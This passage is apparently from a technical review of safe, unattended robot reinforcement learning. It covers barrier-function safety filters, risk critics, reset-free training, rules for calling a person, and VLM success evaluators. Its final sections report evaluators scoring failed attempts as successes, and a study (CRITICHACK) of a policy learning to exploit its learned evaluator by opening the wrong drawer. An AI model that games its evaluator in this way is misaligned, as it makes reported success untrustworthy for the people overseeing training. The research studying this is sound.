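A safety filter is a layer that checks each proposed movement and alters or blocks it if it would break a limit. Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues (2025), in *Back to Base*, set out the standard mathematics. Let x be the state of the system, such as its positions and speeds, and u the command to the motors. The designers choose a function h so that the safe set contains every state with

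h(x) ≥ 0

For an arm near a cup, h could be the distance to the cup minus the required clearance. The filter also needs a model of how the state changes, ẋ = f₀(x) + g₀(x)u, where f₀ describes motion without a command and g₀ the effect of the command. A command satisfies the control barrier condition if

∇h(x)ᵀ(f₀(x) + g₀(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases with h. So h may fall quickly when the robot is far from danger, only slowly near the edge of the safe set, and not at all on the edge itself. The filter then makes the smallest change to the policy's command that satisfies the condition:

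u* = argmin ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to the barrier condition

If α(h) = 2h, with h in metres and speed in metres per second, an arm 10 cm outside the clearance around the cup may approach at no more than 0.2 m/s. At 1 cm, the limit is 0.02 m/s. If the policy proposes moving straight towards the cup at 0.5 m/s from 10 cm, the filter reduces the speed to 0.2 m/s, but it doesn't change a movement away from the cup.

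If every command satisfies the condition, the robot is mathematically guaranteed to stay in the safe set. The guarantee holds only if the model and the state estimate are correct and the motors can always carry out some safe command. For example, if the camera's estimate of the cup's position is 5 cm too far away, the filter keeps the arm out of the wrong region.

Real arms also cannot change speed instantly. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) therefore applies barrier conditions to acceleration. On an arm with seven joints and a humanoid with 19, this method substantially reduced constraint violations without measurably harming normal performance. Some violations remained, so a plan that includes a filter still has to allow for them.

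When no adequate model exists, engineers can train the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for the closest action that a learned critic rates as safe. If the search finds none, a fallback policy takes over. The safety guarantee then depends on the critic's accuracy.

Filters can also slow training. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a safety layer hampers exploration, particularly at the start, and estimating the constraints from data can restrict exploration further. The policy may also come to depend on the filter. Begzadić and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained with their filter still needs it when deployed. *CBF-RL* (2025) combined a filter with a matching reward during training in simulation, and a humanoid then climbed stairs without an active filter. That is useful for deployment, but there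 is good reason to keep the filter on while a robot is still learning on hardware, because the next update may change what the policy has learned.

### Bringing the robot home in time

A filter that only avoids danger can leave the robot stranded, as when a drone avoids every obstacle but runs out of battery far from its charger. Begzadić and colleagues therefore designed a filter that also requires the robot to reach a target region by a deadline.

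They first compute a value V(x, t) for every state and time. It is zero or higher if the robot can still reach the target by the deadline without entering a forbidden region, even under the worst disturbance in the model. The filter treats V as a safety function that changes with time. Its condition is

∂V/∂t + min over d of ∇V(x, t)ᵀ f(x, u, d) ≥ −α(V(x, t))

where d is the disturbance and f now describes the full motion of the system. Early in an episode, the robot can be almost anywhere safe and still have time to return, so the filter rarely interferes. As the deadline approaches, fewer positions allow a safe return and the filter increasingly steers the robot home. The method assumes that the robot can remain safely in the target region once it arrives, which is reasonable for a docking station.

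They tested it on a simulated cart that learns to swing up a pole. Each episode lasted 15 seconds, and the cart had to finish in a small target region, almost at rest. The table gives the share of training episodes that entered an unsafe region, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Unsafe episodes | Returned to the target region? |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 99.4% | No |
| Filter that only avoids danger | 0.56% | No |
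| Reach-avoid filter, with resets between episodes | 0.07% | Yes |
| Reach-avoid filter, each episode starting where the last ended | 0% | Yes |

Rewards were similar for all four methods, so in this test the filter did little to slow learning. The problem was very small, however. The cart and pole have four state variables, so a grid with 50 points per variable has 6.25 million cells. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and a grid of the same resolution would need about 6 × 10²³ cells. Begzadić and colleagues propose approximating the value function with a neural network in future work. The filter also brings back only the robot, so a cube it has knocked to the floor stays there.

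### A walking robot that stays in its training area

In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) used much simpler tools to address similar problems on a physical robot, a four-legged Minitaur weighing about 7 kg. The robot could leave the training area or fall over while learning to walk, and in earlier work people had intervened hundreds of times in a single training run.

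To keep the robot in the area, the researchers trained it to walk both forwards and backwards. Before each episode, a scheduling program chose the direction that led towards the centre. Even a poorly trained policy usually moved the robot slightly towards the centre, which was enough. If the robot approached the edge, the program ended the episode early.

To reduce falls, one walking robot was trained with limits of 15° on forward and backward tilt and 30° on sideways tilt. A second critic learned to predict how well the robot would stay within these limits. Training balanced this prediction against the walking reward, using an automatically adjusted weight. Such a constraint makes falls less likely but, unlike a filter, doesn't block dangerous movements. When the robot fell, a hand-designed controller took more than 12 seconds to stand it up again.

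On flat ground measuring 5 by 2 metres, the robot learned to walk in both directions in about 1.5 hours. Two of the three runs needed no manual resets, and the third needed two because the robot got stuck in a corner. On a soft mattress and on doormats, where the training areas were smaller, the team had to reset the robot 20 to 30 times during sessions of 4.5 to 5.5 hours. That is about once every 9 to 17 minutes, too often to leave the robot alone.

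In simulation, choosing the direction this way reduced exits from the area to between 5% and 10% of the number with ordinary training. The tilt constraint reduced falls from more than 100 to about 40. A carefully tuned fixed penalty reduced falls further, but tuning it on a real robot would cause falls.

The scheduling program needed the robot's position, and the set-up included motion capture. If the position estimate were less accurate, the robot would have to turn back earlier. This would shrink its usable area, and the mattress results suggest that a smaller area means more calls for help.

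### Learning to avoid risk

Tilt limits and clearances are easy to specify, but it is harder to specify when a connector will jam. A robot can learn such hazards from examples of failures, but somebody or something has to produce those failures.

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) moved a driving policy from simulation to a one-tenth-scale car without a protective layer. The car crashed into the track walls and needed about eight minutes of further training to drive steadily, even though the reward penalised collisions.

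Thananjeyan and colleagues moved most of these failures into a supervised phase before training. They deliberately steered the surgical robot towards obstacles and recorded 6,000 transitions, or single control steps, of which 649 included a violation. From these data they trained a risk critic:

Q_risk(s, a) = E[cₜ + γ_risk cₜ₊₁ + γ_risk² cₜ₊₂ + …]

Here c is 1 when a violation occurs, which also ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. If a proposed action's estimated risk exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over and moves the robot somewhere safer.

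The robot then had to reach a target without touching the obstacles, using only an overhead camera image. The ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method. Whenever a violation did occur in this task, the recovery policy was inactive because the critic had not detected the danger. In most of the simulated tasks, however, the recovery policy was usually already active when a violation occurred. A program could have called a person in those cases, but it cannot do so when the critic fails to detect the danger.

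Shithil and Liu (2026) tried to reduce this blind spot with *SEVI*. Its critic estimates both the risk and how well the critic's training data support that estimate, and a recovery policy takes over if the risk is high or the support is weak. On a USB insertion task, they ran three three-hour training sessions for each method. Unsafe events, which included excessive force and entry into forbidden areas, averaged 56 per session without a recovery system, 35 with a critic that estimated only risk, and 15 with SEVI. SEVI also had the highest final success rate, at 83%, compared with 71% without a recovery system.

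Fifteen unsafe events in three hours still averages one every 12 minutes. The preparation also included 200 demonstrations of recovery, plus 50 successful and 50 failed attempts used to set the thresholds. When Shithil and Liu added unfamiliar objects or rearranged the cables, the critic flagged only 57% of unsafe attempts, down from 82% in familiar conditions. This matters for reset-free training because the scene tends to become less familiar during a run.

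Li and colleagues used a learned model to predict failures a few steps ahead. In three hardware tasks with 50 training episodes each, it reduced failures that needed human intervention by 73.1%. People spent 30 to 60 minutes per task demonstrating success, recovery and failure. In longer simulated training of a million steps, about 880 to 3,390 episodes still included a failure, depending on the task.

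Other systems also reduce the risk without removing it. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA on imagined attempts that carry both rewards and safety costs. In a modest number of trials on five real tasks, it succeeded 76% of the time and did so safely 70% of the time, so roughly one success in 13 involved a safety violation. *Safe Resetless Reinforcement Learning* (Gottwald, Schier and Rosenhahn, 2024) combined a risk-averse learner with reset-free training for mobile robots and found that this combination needed less human help than earlier methods.

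These results justify using a risk critic as an extra layer of protection, but not relying on one where a single violation would be serious. In those cases, the fixed limits on the robot's location, speed and force have to be strict enough to keep the outcome acceptable even when the critic fails.

### Harm that stays within the limits

Some designs treat physical limits as a replacement for supervision. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, relies on geometric rules for safety and describes them as needing no additional supervision. This may be nearly true for a sturdy valve bolted inside a locked enclosure, but the claim is much weaker when the robot handles loose objects.

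A sideways push of about 1 N at a height of 10 cm can tip an open cup of water that weighs 300 g and has a base 7 cm wide, if the cup doesn't slide first. The compliant arm in the earlier example can exert 10 N, so it can spill the water without coming near its force limit. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe a robot that knocks over a milk carton in a fridge. Someone then has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton before training can continue. Li and colleagues give the example of broken glass, and note that reset-free methods cannot easily repair such failures. Spills and broken glass are both irreversible states, and they can get worse while nobody is there, for example if water reaches a power supply or the gripper spreads the fragments.

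A motor pushing against a jammed object may stay within its torque limit and still overheat after several hours, so force limits don't prevent fires. Temperature cut-offs and a smoke detector that disconnects the power protect against fire more directly than any limit on movement.

A filter can't protect a person who enters unnoticed, because it can only keep the arm away from hazards in its model. If that model contains only a cup and a table, the filter does nothing to protect a hand reaching between them. An enclosure whose gate cuts the power when opened protects people without relying on the camera. Machinery law and standards set further requirements. Limiting the arm to low speed and force is still useful in case someone gets past the gate.

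For each object in the workspace, whoever approves the run should ask what the robot could do to it without breaking any limit, and how bad the damage would be if nobody noticed until morning. If the damage would be unacceptable, the team can either remove the object or add a sensor that detects the event and have someone close enough to respond.

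## Replacing the manual reset and deciding when to call a person

Physical limits can prevent serious damage, but a robot that trains alone also needs a way to start its next attempt without a person resetting the scene, for example by putting a fallen cube back on the table. The robot can learn a second policy that undoes the task, practise several tasks that prepare the scene for one another, or pick whichever task suits the scene left by its last attempt. Each approach works only under certain conditions, and when those fail, a program has to detect that practice has stalled and call a person.

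### A second policy that undoes the task

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies that alternate. The forward policy attempts the task. The reset policy then tries to return the robot and objects to a starting state, and receives a high reward for states that resemble one. Both learn off-policy, so each can use the other's experience.

The reset policy's critic, Q_reset(s, a), estimates how well a reset would go if the robot took action a in situation s. If the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, this is roughly the probability of getting back. The system checks it at every step:

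1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. If Q_reset(s, a) is above a threshold, Q_min, the robot carries out the action.
3. If it is below the threshold, the system aborts the attempt before the robot moves, and the reset policy takes over.
4. If the reset policy fails to reach a starting state in N consecutive episodes, the system requests a manual reset.

At the start of training, the reset policy can undo very little, so attempts end early. As the reset policy improves, the forward policy can move further from the starting state.

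All the experiments were in simulation. In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. On a puck-pushing task, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half the manual resets. In a separate test of N on that task, allowing one reset attempt before calling for help used 64% fewer manual resets than ordinary training would have. Allowing four attempts reduced them by a further factor of 2.5, but also lowered the reward by up to a quarter, because a stuck robot learns nothing while it keeps trying. Eysenbach and colleagues say that N should depend on how burdensome a manual reset is.

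The safeguard depends on the critic, which can be badly wrong about unfamiliar situations. The researchers therefore trained 20 critics from different random starting points and usually aborted if any of them gave a value below the threshold. With a single critic, the robot failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many manual resets.

The method also needs a task the robot can undo. No reset policy can reverse cutting, gluing or pouring, so a person or a machine has to supply fresh material after every success. The system must be able to recognise a successful reset too, and without state sensors it has to do so from camera images.

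### Returning to useful states instead of one starting state

Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Self-Improving Robots*, took the idea to hardware in 2023 with a system called MEDAL++. A person first gives 50 demonstrations of the task and 50 of undoing it. The undo policy then learns to bring the scene to any state that occurs on the way to the goal in the forward demonstrations. Its reward is

r(s) = −log(1 − C(s))

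where C is a classifier that separates demonstrated states from those the undo policy has reached itself. C(s) is close to 1 when the scene looks like part of a demonstration. The task policy therefore starts sometimes near the goal and sometimes far from it. R3L's perturbation controller, which seeks novelty, can carry the robot away from anything relevant when the workspace is large.

A robot arm practised each of four tasks for 30 hours. People reset the scene during the first half hour to add variety, and then about once an hour on average, although they sometimes left the robot alone for several hours. In 50 trials per task, the robot hung a cloth on a hook 62% of the time after practice, compared with 26% for a policy that only imitated the demonstrations. Success rose from 12% to 46% at covering a bowl with a cloth, and from 4% to 52% at inserting a peg. These figures are for the best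 checkpoint of each method, so they somewhat overstate the performance of both.

Data from other tasks can replace some of the demonstrations. Walke, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Start From Scratch*, trained one policy on many earlier pick-and-place tasks and used it as the starting point for learning both to do and to undo a new task. This works if the new task resembles the old ones closely enough that the policy sometimes succeeds. The robot still got stuck in some states. In one hardware task, a person reset the scene every 400 steps, or once every 20 attempts.

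### Tasks that prepare the scene for one another

Undoing a complicated task in one go can be harder than doing it. If a robot hand drops an object that it was turning in its palm, a reset policy would have to find the object, grasp it, lift it and roll it back into the palm. Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, made each of these steps a task in its own right, with its own policy, reward and replay buffer. A hand-written program, the task graph, chooses the next task from the position of the object:

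- If the object is in the air and the palm faces up, practise turning it.
- If the object is in the air but the palm doesn't face up, practise flipping the hand over.
- If the object is on the table but too far from the centre, practise moving it back, or push it somewhere new if moving it back was the previous task.
- Otherwise, practise lifting it.

When the robot drops an object, it can then practise picking it up. At first it spends most of its time on recentring, because the later tasks depend on the earlier ones. If recentring, lifting and flipping each succeed 20% of the time, fewer than 1% of attempts to do all three in a row reach the turning task. If each succeeds 80% of the time, about half do.

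The robot was a four-fingered hand on an arm, with 22 joints in total. It trained for about 60 hours without human intervention and reached about 70% success at turning a three-pronged object in its palm. On a second set of tasks, fitting a pipe into a hose attachment on a wall, it reached just over 60% success after about 25 hours. Few other hardware experiments have run for so long without help.

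The equipment is part of the explanation. A motion-capture system tracked the object in the turning experiment, so the task graph and the rewards used ground-truth state. The hand was also unusually sturdy and could run for more than 100 hours without breaking. A team that copies the task graph but replaces motion capture with a camera should expect wrong decisions about which task comes next. The graph also has no instruction to call a person, so if the object ended up out of reach, the program would alternate between recentring and pushing until somebody checked on it.

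### Choosing a task to suit the scene

A robot that could restore any scene would already have much of the skill it is supposed to learn. *Find Something You Can't Do* uses this argument to justify abandoning restoration. Its system, FIND, needs only one useful task the robot can attempt in the current scene.

The experiment used two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. These allow eight tasks in four reversible pairs: putting a cube into the bowl and taking it out, stacking and unstacking the cubes, opening and closing the drawer, and hanging up the mug and taking it down. Among the tasks that the VLM judges possible, the program chooses at random, with probability

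P(task i) = wᵢ / (sum of w over the possible tasks), where wᵢ = max(ε, 1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the success rate over the last 20 attempts at task i, and ε is a small minimum that keeps well-learned tasks in rotation. If three tasks are possible and their recent success rates are 90%, 80% and 30%, the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so the robot practises the weakest task 70% of the time.

The underlying VLA stays fixed after initial training on 400 demonstrations. A small additional policy learns limited corrections to the VLA's movements, and the robot applies a correction only if the critic predicts a benefit. Success rose from 55% to 71.9%, but the rise was much smaller without this check or without the preference for weak tasks.

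The researchers tested five VLMs on picking tasks in 100 scenes and on scoring attempts from 100 pairs of before-and-after images. The one they chose, GPT-5.6 Terra, picked a possible task in 96 scenes and agreed with the human label on all 100 pairs. The other four picked a possible task in 88 to 96 scenes and agreed with the label on 95 to 98 pairs. GPT-5.6 Terra took 6.7 seconds per episode to do both jobs, or 51 minutes over the 456 episodes of the six-hour run. Kimi K3, the slowest model, would have taken more than six hours for the same episodes.

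One error in picking a task can lead to more. If the VLM selects a task that the scene doesn't allow, the attempt fails, the recorded success rate for that task falls, and the program selects it more often. If this happened in 4% of 456 episodes, there would be about 18 such attempts. That is probably tolerable, but a log of them would show whether they concentrate on one task.

The 30 interventions in the six-hour run had these causes:

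| Cause | Interventions |
|---|---|
| The robot dropped an object in an awkward position | 21 |
| Objects ended up in positions that made them hard to separate | 7 |
| An object was out of reach | 2 |

That is one intervention every 12 minutes on average, and the longest stretch without one was 48 minutes. If a person took ten minutes to arrive each time, the robot would practise for only about 55% of the night. With one call an hour, as in the MEDAL++ experiments, it would practise for 86%. With FIND, a person no longer has to reset the scene after every attempt, but these results suggest someone still has to stay in the building.

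| System | Source of the next starting state | What it needs | Human help in the reported test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave No Trace, by Eysenbach and colleagues | A policy that returns to the start | A task the robot can undo, and a way to recognise a successful reset | Half the usual manual resets on a simulated pushing task |
| MEDAL++, by Sharma and colleagues | A policy that returns to demonstrated states | Demonstrations of doing and undoing the task | About one reset an hour during 30 hours |
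| ARIEL, by Walke and colleagues | An undo skill adapted from earlier tasks | Data from similar tasks | One reset every 20 attempts in one task |
| MTRF, by Gupta and colleagues | Another task in a hand-written graph | Tasks whose successes lead into one another, and reliable object positions | None in about 60 hours |
| FIND, in *Find Something You Can't Do* | Whatever the last attempt left | A list of compatible tasks that the policy can sometimes do already | 30 interventions in six hours |

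The tasks, robots and rules for stepping in all differ, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods, but it gives planners a realistic range for how often a person will have to step in.

### What counts as stuck

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) defines a state as reversible if it belongs to the same connected part of the environment as the starting states, so that some sequence of actions leads back to them. A state is irreversible only if no policy could return from it. If an arm bolted to a table drops a peg on the floor, the resulting state is irreversible, however skilled the arm becomes.

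Most of FIND's interventions don't fit this definition. The objects were within reach in 28 of the 30 cases, and a more skilful policy could probably have recovered many of them. A program that called for help only when an object left the workspace would have done so in just the other two cases.

Zhang and Weihs (2023), in *When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset*, call such states near-irreversible. For example, an apple may have rolled behind another object or to the limit of the arm's reach. Which states are near-irreversible depends on the current policy, and so changes during training. A robot may be unable to retrieve an object from a corner at first, but do it easily after 20 hours of practice. Zhang and Weihs argue that hand-made labels therefore miss many of the states in which learning has effectively stopped.

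A barrier around the table is a cheap way to prevent the strict kind of trouble, and Zhang and Weihs note that reset-free experiments often include one. A barrier would have prevented at most two of FIND's calls to a person. Before building anything more elaborate, the team can check the log from attended sessions to see which kind of trouble the robot gets into.

### Learning to recognise irreversible states

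PAINT, a method proposed by Xie and colleagues, trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the current state is reversible. The robot practises until the estimate falls below 0.5, and the program then calls a person, who restores the scene and labels states visited since the last call. The classifier then trains on all the labels collected so far.

Labelling every state would take far too long, but the labels have a simple structure. If the robot could still recover at one moment, it could also have recovered at every earlier moment. Once it can't recover, it never can again without help. So the person only has to find the point at which the state became irreversible, and a binary search does this quickly:

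1. Look at the middle of the recorded stretch.
2. If the state there is reversible, the change came later, so search the second half. If not, search the first half.
3. Repeat until only one step remains.

For a stretch of 25,000 steps, this takes about 15 answers instead of 25,000. On hardware, it would require a recording of the whole stretch. The shortcut is less reliable for near-irreversible states, because a lucky bump can free a stuck object, and the labels then change more than once.

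PAINT also teaches the policy to stay out of trouble. An action that leads to an irreversible state gets the value

Q = (R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

where R_min is the lowest reward in the task and ε is an extra penalty. This is the total for receiving slightly less than the worst reward forever. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, it equals −10. If actions have predictable results, any action that keeps the state reversible is worth at least −9.9, so the policy always has a reason to prefer it.

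This argument assumes correct labels. Xie and colleagues also prove a bound for an imperfect classifier. If its estimate is never wrong by more than δ in any state, the resulting policy loses at most

2δ(R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)²

With the same numbers and δ at 0.01, the bound is 220, but the best possible total reward is 100. The theorem therefore gives no practical assurance unless the classifier is almost perfect everywhere, so the evidence for PAINT comes from its experiments.

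PAINT needed 80 manual resets in a simulated mug-moving task and 124 in a simulated peg-insertion task on a table without raised edges. This is roughly one call per 25,000 steps, or one every 42 minutes at ten steps per second. The calls became rarer as training progressed. The mug task used about 1,020 labels and the peg task about 2,080. At five seconds per label, labelling for the peg task would take nearly three hours. In a simple maze, labelling only the states the classifier was unsure about reduced the number of labels from about 3,260 to fewer than 100, with similar success, so the other tasks could probably use fewer labels too.

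All these experiments were in simulation, and one step in the method is a poor fit for an unattended robot. After the classifier raises the alarm, the robot takes a series of random actions (300 in the mug and peg tasks) before the person resets it. These actions give the classifier more examples, and learning in the maze was slower without them. On hardware, they would mean half a minute of random movement beside an object that has just fallen or jammed. A team using PAINT should stop the arm at the alarm, even if learning is slower.

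The classifier can also miss irreversible states. Xie and colleagues warn that if these states first appear late in training, it may label them reversible and considerably delay the call to a person. Meanwhile, the robot keeps practising in a scene where it can't succeed, so the plan needs another trigger that doesn't depend on this classifier.

### Noticing that nothing new is happening

Zhang and Weihs's method could provide that trigger without labels. While an apple is within reach, it keeps moving, so the states the robot visits are varied. Once the apple rolls out of reach, the states become much more alike. The program divides the states recorded since the last reset into blocks, measures the variety within each block, and requests a reset once enough blocks fall below a threshold. Several measures of variety, including entropy and standard deviation, worked about equally well.

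On a simulated navigation task, their system reached 55.1% success in unfamiliar houses with 635 resets, while ordinary training reached 50.4% with about two million. Of the 635 resets, 592 came in the first half of training. Navigation is an easy case, since the robot can't drop or break anything, but the method also reduced resets in simulated tasks of moving objects.

Their results on a peg-insertion task suggest that calling people as rarely as possible can waste much of a robot's practice. They compared training runs with resets scheduled at intervals from 1,000 to 250,000 steps. Policies that were reset more often learned in far fewer steps, but progress per reset was about the same at every interval, so most of the steps in the long intervals seem to have added little. A low number of interventions therefore doesn't show that a robot copes well alone, because it may have spent hours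 stuck before anyone came.

Falling variety is a late signal by design, because several low-variety blocks have to accumulate first. With three blocks of 300 steps at ten steps per second, the robot would be stuck for at least a minute and a half before the signal appeared. That delay is acceptable when a cube is stuck in a corner. The method gives no warning of trouble that increases variety, such as a gripper pushing broken glass around the table.

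### When another attempt is cheaper than a call

A robot that has just failed may not be stuck. In October 2026, Telrandhe and Sharma tested how long a robot should keep trying before it calls a person, using the low-cost arm that moves a cube into a tray and back. Under their simple feasibility rule, the robot attempts whichever task the cube's position allows and calls a person only if the cube is out of reach. Under the alternative rule, it also calls a person after two consecutive failures. They compared the two rules using their ledger of what each attempt cost.

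| | Feasibility rule | Retry limit of two |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 3 | 2 |
| Robot time | 30.9 minutes | 20.1 minutes |
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 | 21 of 32 |
| Execution time spent on failures | 27% | 36% |
| Robot time per success | 50 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Interventions per success | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Human time per success | 2.3 seconds | 10.4 seconds |

The retry limit caused little of the difference between the two rules, although it looks worse on every measure. Of the 10.4 seconds of human time per success, 7.1 went on cubes knocked out of reach, which can happen under either rule, 2.5 on setting up, and only 0.8 on unnecessary calls triggered by the limit. Without one repair that lasted 130 seconds, the total would have been about 4.2 seconds per success.

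Five sessions are only weak evidence that one rule is better than the other. If the two rules were equally good, a gap in success rates at least this large would arise about one time in five. Five of the six interventions under the retry limit happened in one session. Telrandhe and Sharma call the result a first measurement and plan 20 sessions per rule.

A "place" attempt straight after a failed one succeeded in 8 of 13 cases, compared with 28 of 47 for all "place" attempts. There was no sign that a failure made the next attempt less likely to succeed, although 13 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If failures are independent, a sensible limit on failures in a row before the robot calls a person depends on how often the task fails. A task that fails 40% of the time, as "place" did, will fail twice in a row in 16% of pairs, so a limit of two would often call a person unnecessarily.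 The "retrieve" task failed in only 2 of 32 attempts, so two failures in a row would happen by chance about once in 250 pairs and would be good evidence of a problem. For "place", it would take five failures in a row to bring the probability down to about 1%.

Telrandhe and Sharma want to replace fixed limits with prices. In their proposed rule, the program calls a person if

(p_fresh − p_now) × 50 s > λ × 8.8 s

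The left side is the improvement in the chance of success after a reset, multiplied by the usual robot time per success. On the right, 8.8 seconds is the time a requested reset took, and λ is the value of a second of human time relative to a second of robot time. When λ is 1, a reset has to raise the chance of success by about 17 percentage points. In a replay of the logs, the rule gave no reason to call a person at any of the ten points where calling was optional.

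That formula works when a person is sitting next to the robot. If answering a call takes ten minutes, the right side becomes 600 seconds and the left can never exceed 50, so with λ at 1 even a hopelessly stuck robot would never call for help. The formula fails here because it counts only the next attempt. A robot that stays stuck for the remaining six hours of a night loses about 430 successes at 50 seconds each, which easily justifies a ten-minute visit. For an unattended run, the formula needs to count all the practice lost until the next planned visit.

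The ledger doesn't record damage, either. A retry limit also caps how often the robot can repeat a harmful movement, such as pressing on a jammed drawer, which can justify the limit even where it adds time.

### Dangers the robot has not met

With all the learned safeguards, the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one, a weakness that Eysenbach and colleagues point out. The 80 resets in PAINT's mug task are little work if each one means picking up a mug, but they would be a serious problem if each one meant a broken mug.

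The best reply is to give the robot the experience in advance, so that it learns about a hazard without causing it during an unattended run. In the mug task, PAINT began with 1,000 generated examples of irreversible states and 100 demonstrations. With a physical robot, a person could put the cube on the floor, wedge it behind the bowl or tangle the cable, and photograph the result. Supervised practice can also provide examples, as when Thananjeyan and colleagues steered a surgical robot towards obstacles before training.

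This works only for hazards that somebody anticipated and for ones similar enough for the classifier to recognize. Greater caution can't fully fill the gap, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar doesn't learn. In the grid world, Eysenbach and colleagues compared aborting an attempt when any critic predicted trouble with aborting only when all of them did. With a high threshold, the agent explored enough to solve the task only under the second rule.

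So learned detection suits minor, frequent problems, because the first few are tolerable, but not problems that would be unacceptable even once.

### Changes that can be undone and still do harm

A robot's reversible actions are often unsafe, contrary to the intuition Leave No Trace starts from. A robot can wear out a drawer's runner by slamming the drawer and reopening it a thousand times, chip a cup and put it back exactly where it was, or press a person's hand against the table and then let go. In each case the robot returns to a state from which it can practise, so a reset critic or a reversibility classifier has nothing to flag.

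This happens because a reset counts as successful when the sensors detect no difference between the final state and the starting state. Eysenbach and colleagues joke that if nobody can tell the two apart, the robot really has left no trace. But a low-resolution camera won't show a hairline crack, so the system would record a perfect reset despite the damage.

These methods are meant to keep practice going, and reversibility is a good measure of that, but harm needs its own measure. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest giving each kind of manual reset its own penalty, since breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. This helps with events that lead to a reset, but not with damage that doesn't, such as a chipped cup. For gradual or hidden damage, the plan has to rely on the force and speed limits, records of motor load and joint travel, and someone inspecting the equipment.

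Some of that inspection can happen when the robot calls for help. Whoever comes to free a cube can also take a minute to check the gripper, the cables and the table. But if training goes well, the robot gets stuck less often and may go all night without anyone looking at it, so inspections need their own schedule.

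## Checking the robot's own judgement of success

In an unattended run, the reward usually comes from the success evaluator. If the evaluator mistakes a certain kind of failure for a success, training makes that failure more common. A team therefore needs to know which failures its evaluator mistakes for successes, as well as how many.

### How a robot without sensors scores its attempts

The success classifier in R3L learned from photographs of the finished scene, so every new task needed new photographs. A general-purpose VLM can instead judge a new task from just an instruction. The program sends it frames from a video of the attempt or, as in FIND, one image from before and one from after, and asks whether the robot did the task. Two images are quick to process, but they don't show what happened in between, such as a collision that left no visible mark.

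Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a VLM to score videos of whole robot attempts from 1 (no progress) to 5 (all requirements met). Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, so the researchers created failures by cutting some videos short and pairing others with instructions the robot had not carried out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot can serve as a failed attempt at cleaning the pot. The training set had 45,072 scored examples.

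Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a model on more than a million recordings, including some from simulation and some of people. For each frame, the model estimates how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. In an expert demonstration with T frames, frame t counts as progress t/T. This rule doesn't work for failed attempts, in which progress can rise and fall, so the researchers also trained the model to pick the better of two videos. That let them use failed attempts that nobody had scored. They then tested how well the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, with 1 being a perfect ranking. The model scored 0.31 when trained on progress alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed attempts added as well.

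Evaluators like these can replace much of the human scoring. Lee and colleagues trained a physical arm on two tasks with rewards from a person, from RoboReward and from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model. Each figure comes from 20 test trials.

| Source of the reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
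| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, chance could explain the gaps between RoboReward and the person, but it can't plausibly explain the difference between 15 successes and 2 on the monkey task. Those runs used the same arm, starting policy and learning algorithm, and differed only in the scoring.

### What evaluators get wrong on real robots

Lee and colleagues show three of Gemini's scoring mistakes. In one attempt, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave it a 2. In the third, the model gave a 5 even though the toy monkey was still hanging from the gripper above the towel. When asked about the first video, the model described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, which is how such an attempt usually goes.

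RoboReward makes mistakes too. On 2,831 test examples that people had checked, its scores were off by an average of 0.67 points, the best result among 22 models. The average error ranged from 0.10 to 1.39 depending on which dataset the video came from, so a benchmark average is a poor guide to its accuracy with a particular robot, camera and task. Newer VLMs may do better, since the one in FIND made no scoring errors in its test.

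In a physical experiment, Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. The score was also used to determine when an attempt was over, so these mistakes ended attempts early and rewarded the wrong behaviour. Training with RoboReward raised success from 20% to 55%, while training with Robometer raised it to 85% in 45 minutes or less. On a two-stage task, success stayed at 20% with RoboReward but rose to 70% with Robometer. People still had to reset the scene in all these runs.

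Robometer's accuracy also depends on the task. In a failure-detection test on 100 videos, its F1 score averaged 0.81. F1 combines the share of real failures that the model finds with the share of its failure reports that are correct. The score was 0.94 for moving a banana and 0.58 for folding a towel.

### A policy that learned to open the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the same Luo as in SERL) studied what a policy learns when it trains against Robometer. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a "wrong-object failure" if the arm pulled the upper drawer out by more than another 20 mm, and as an "other failure" if it did not. Most of the other failures achieved little.

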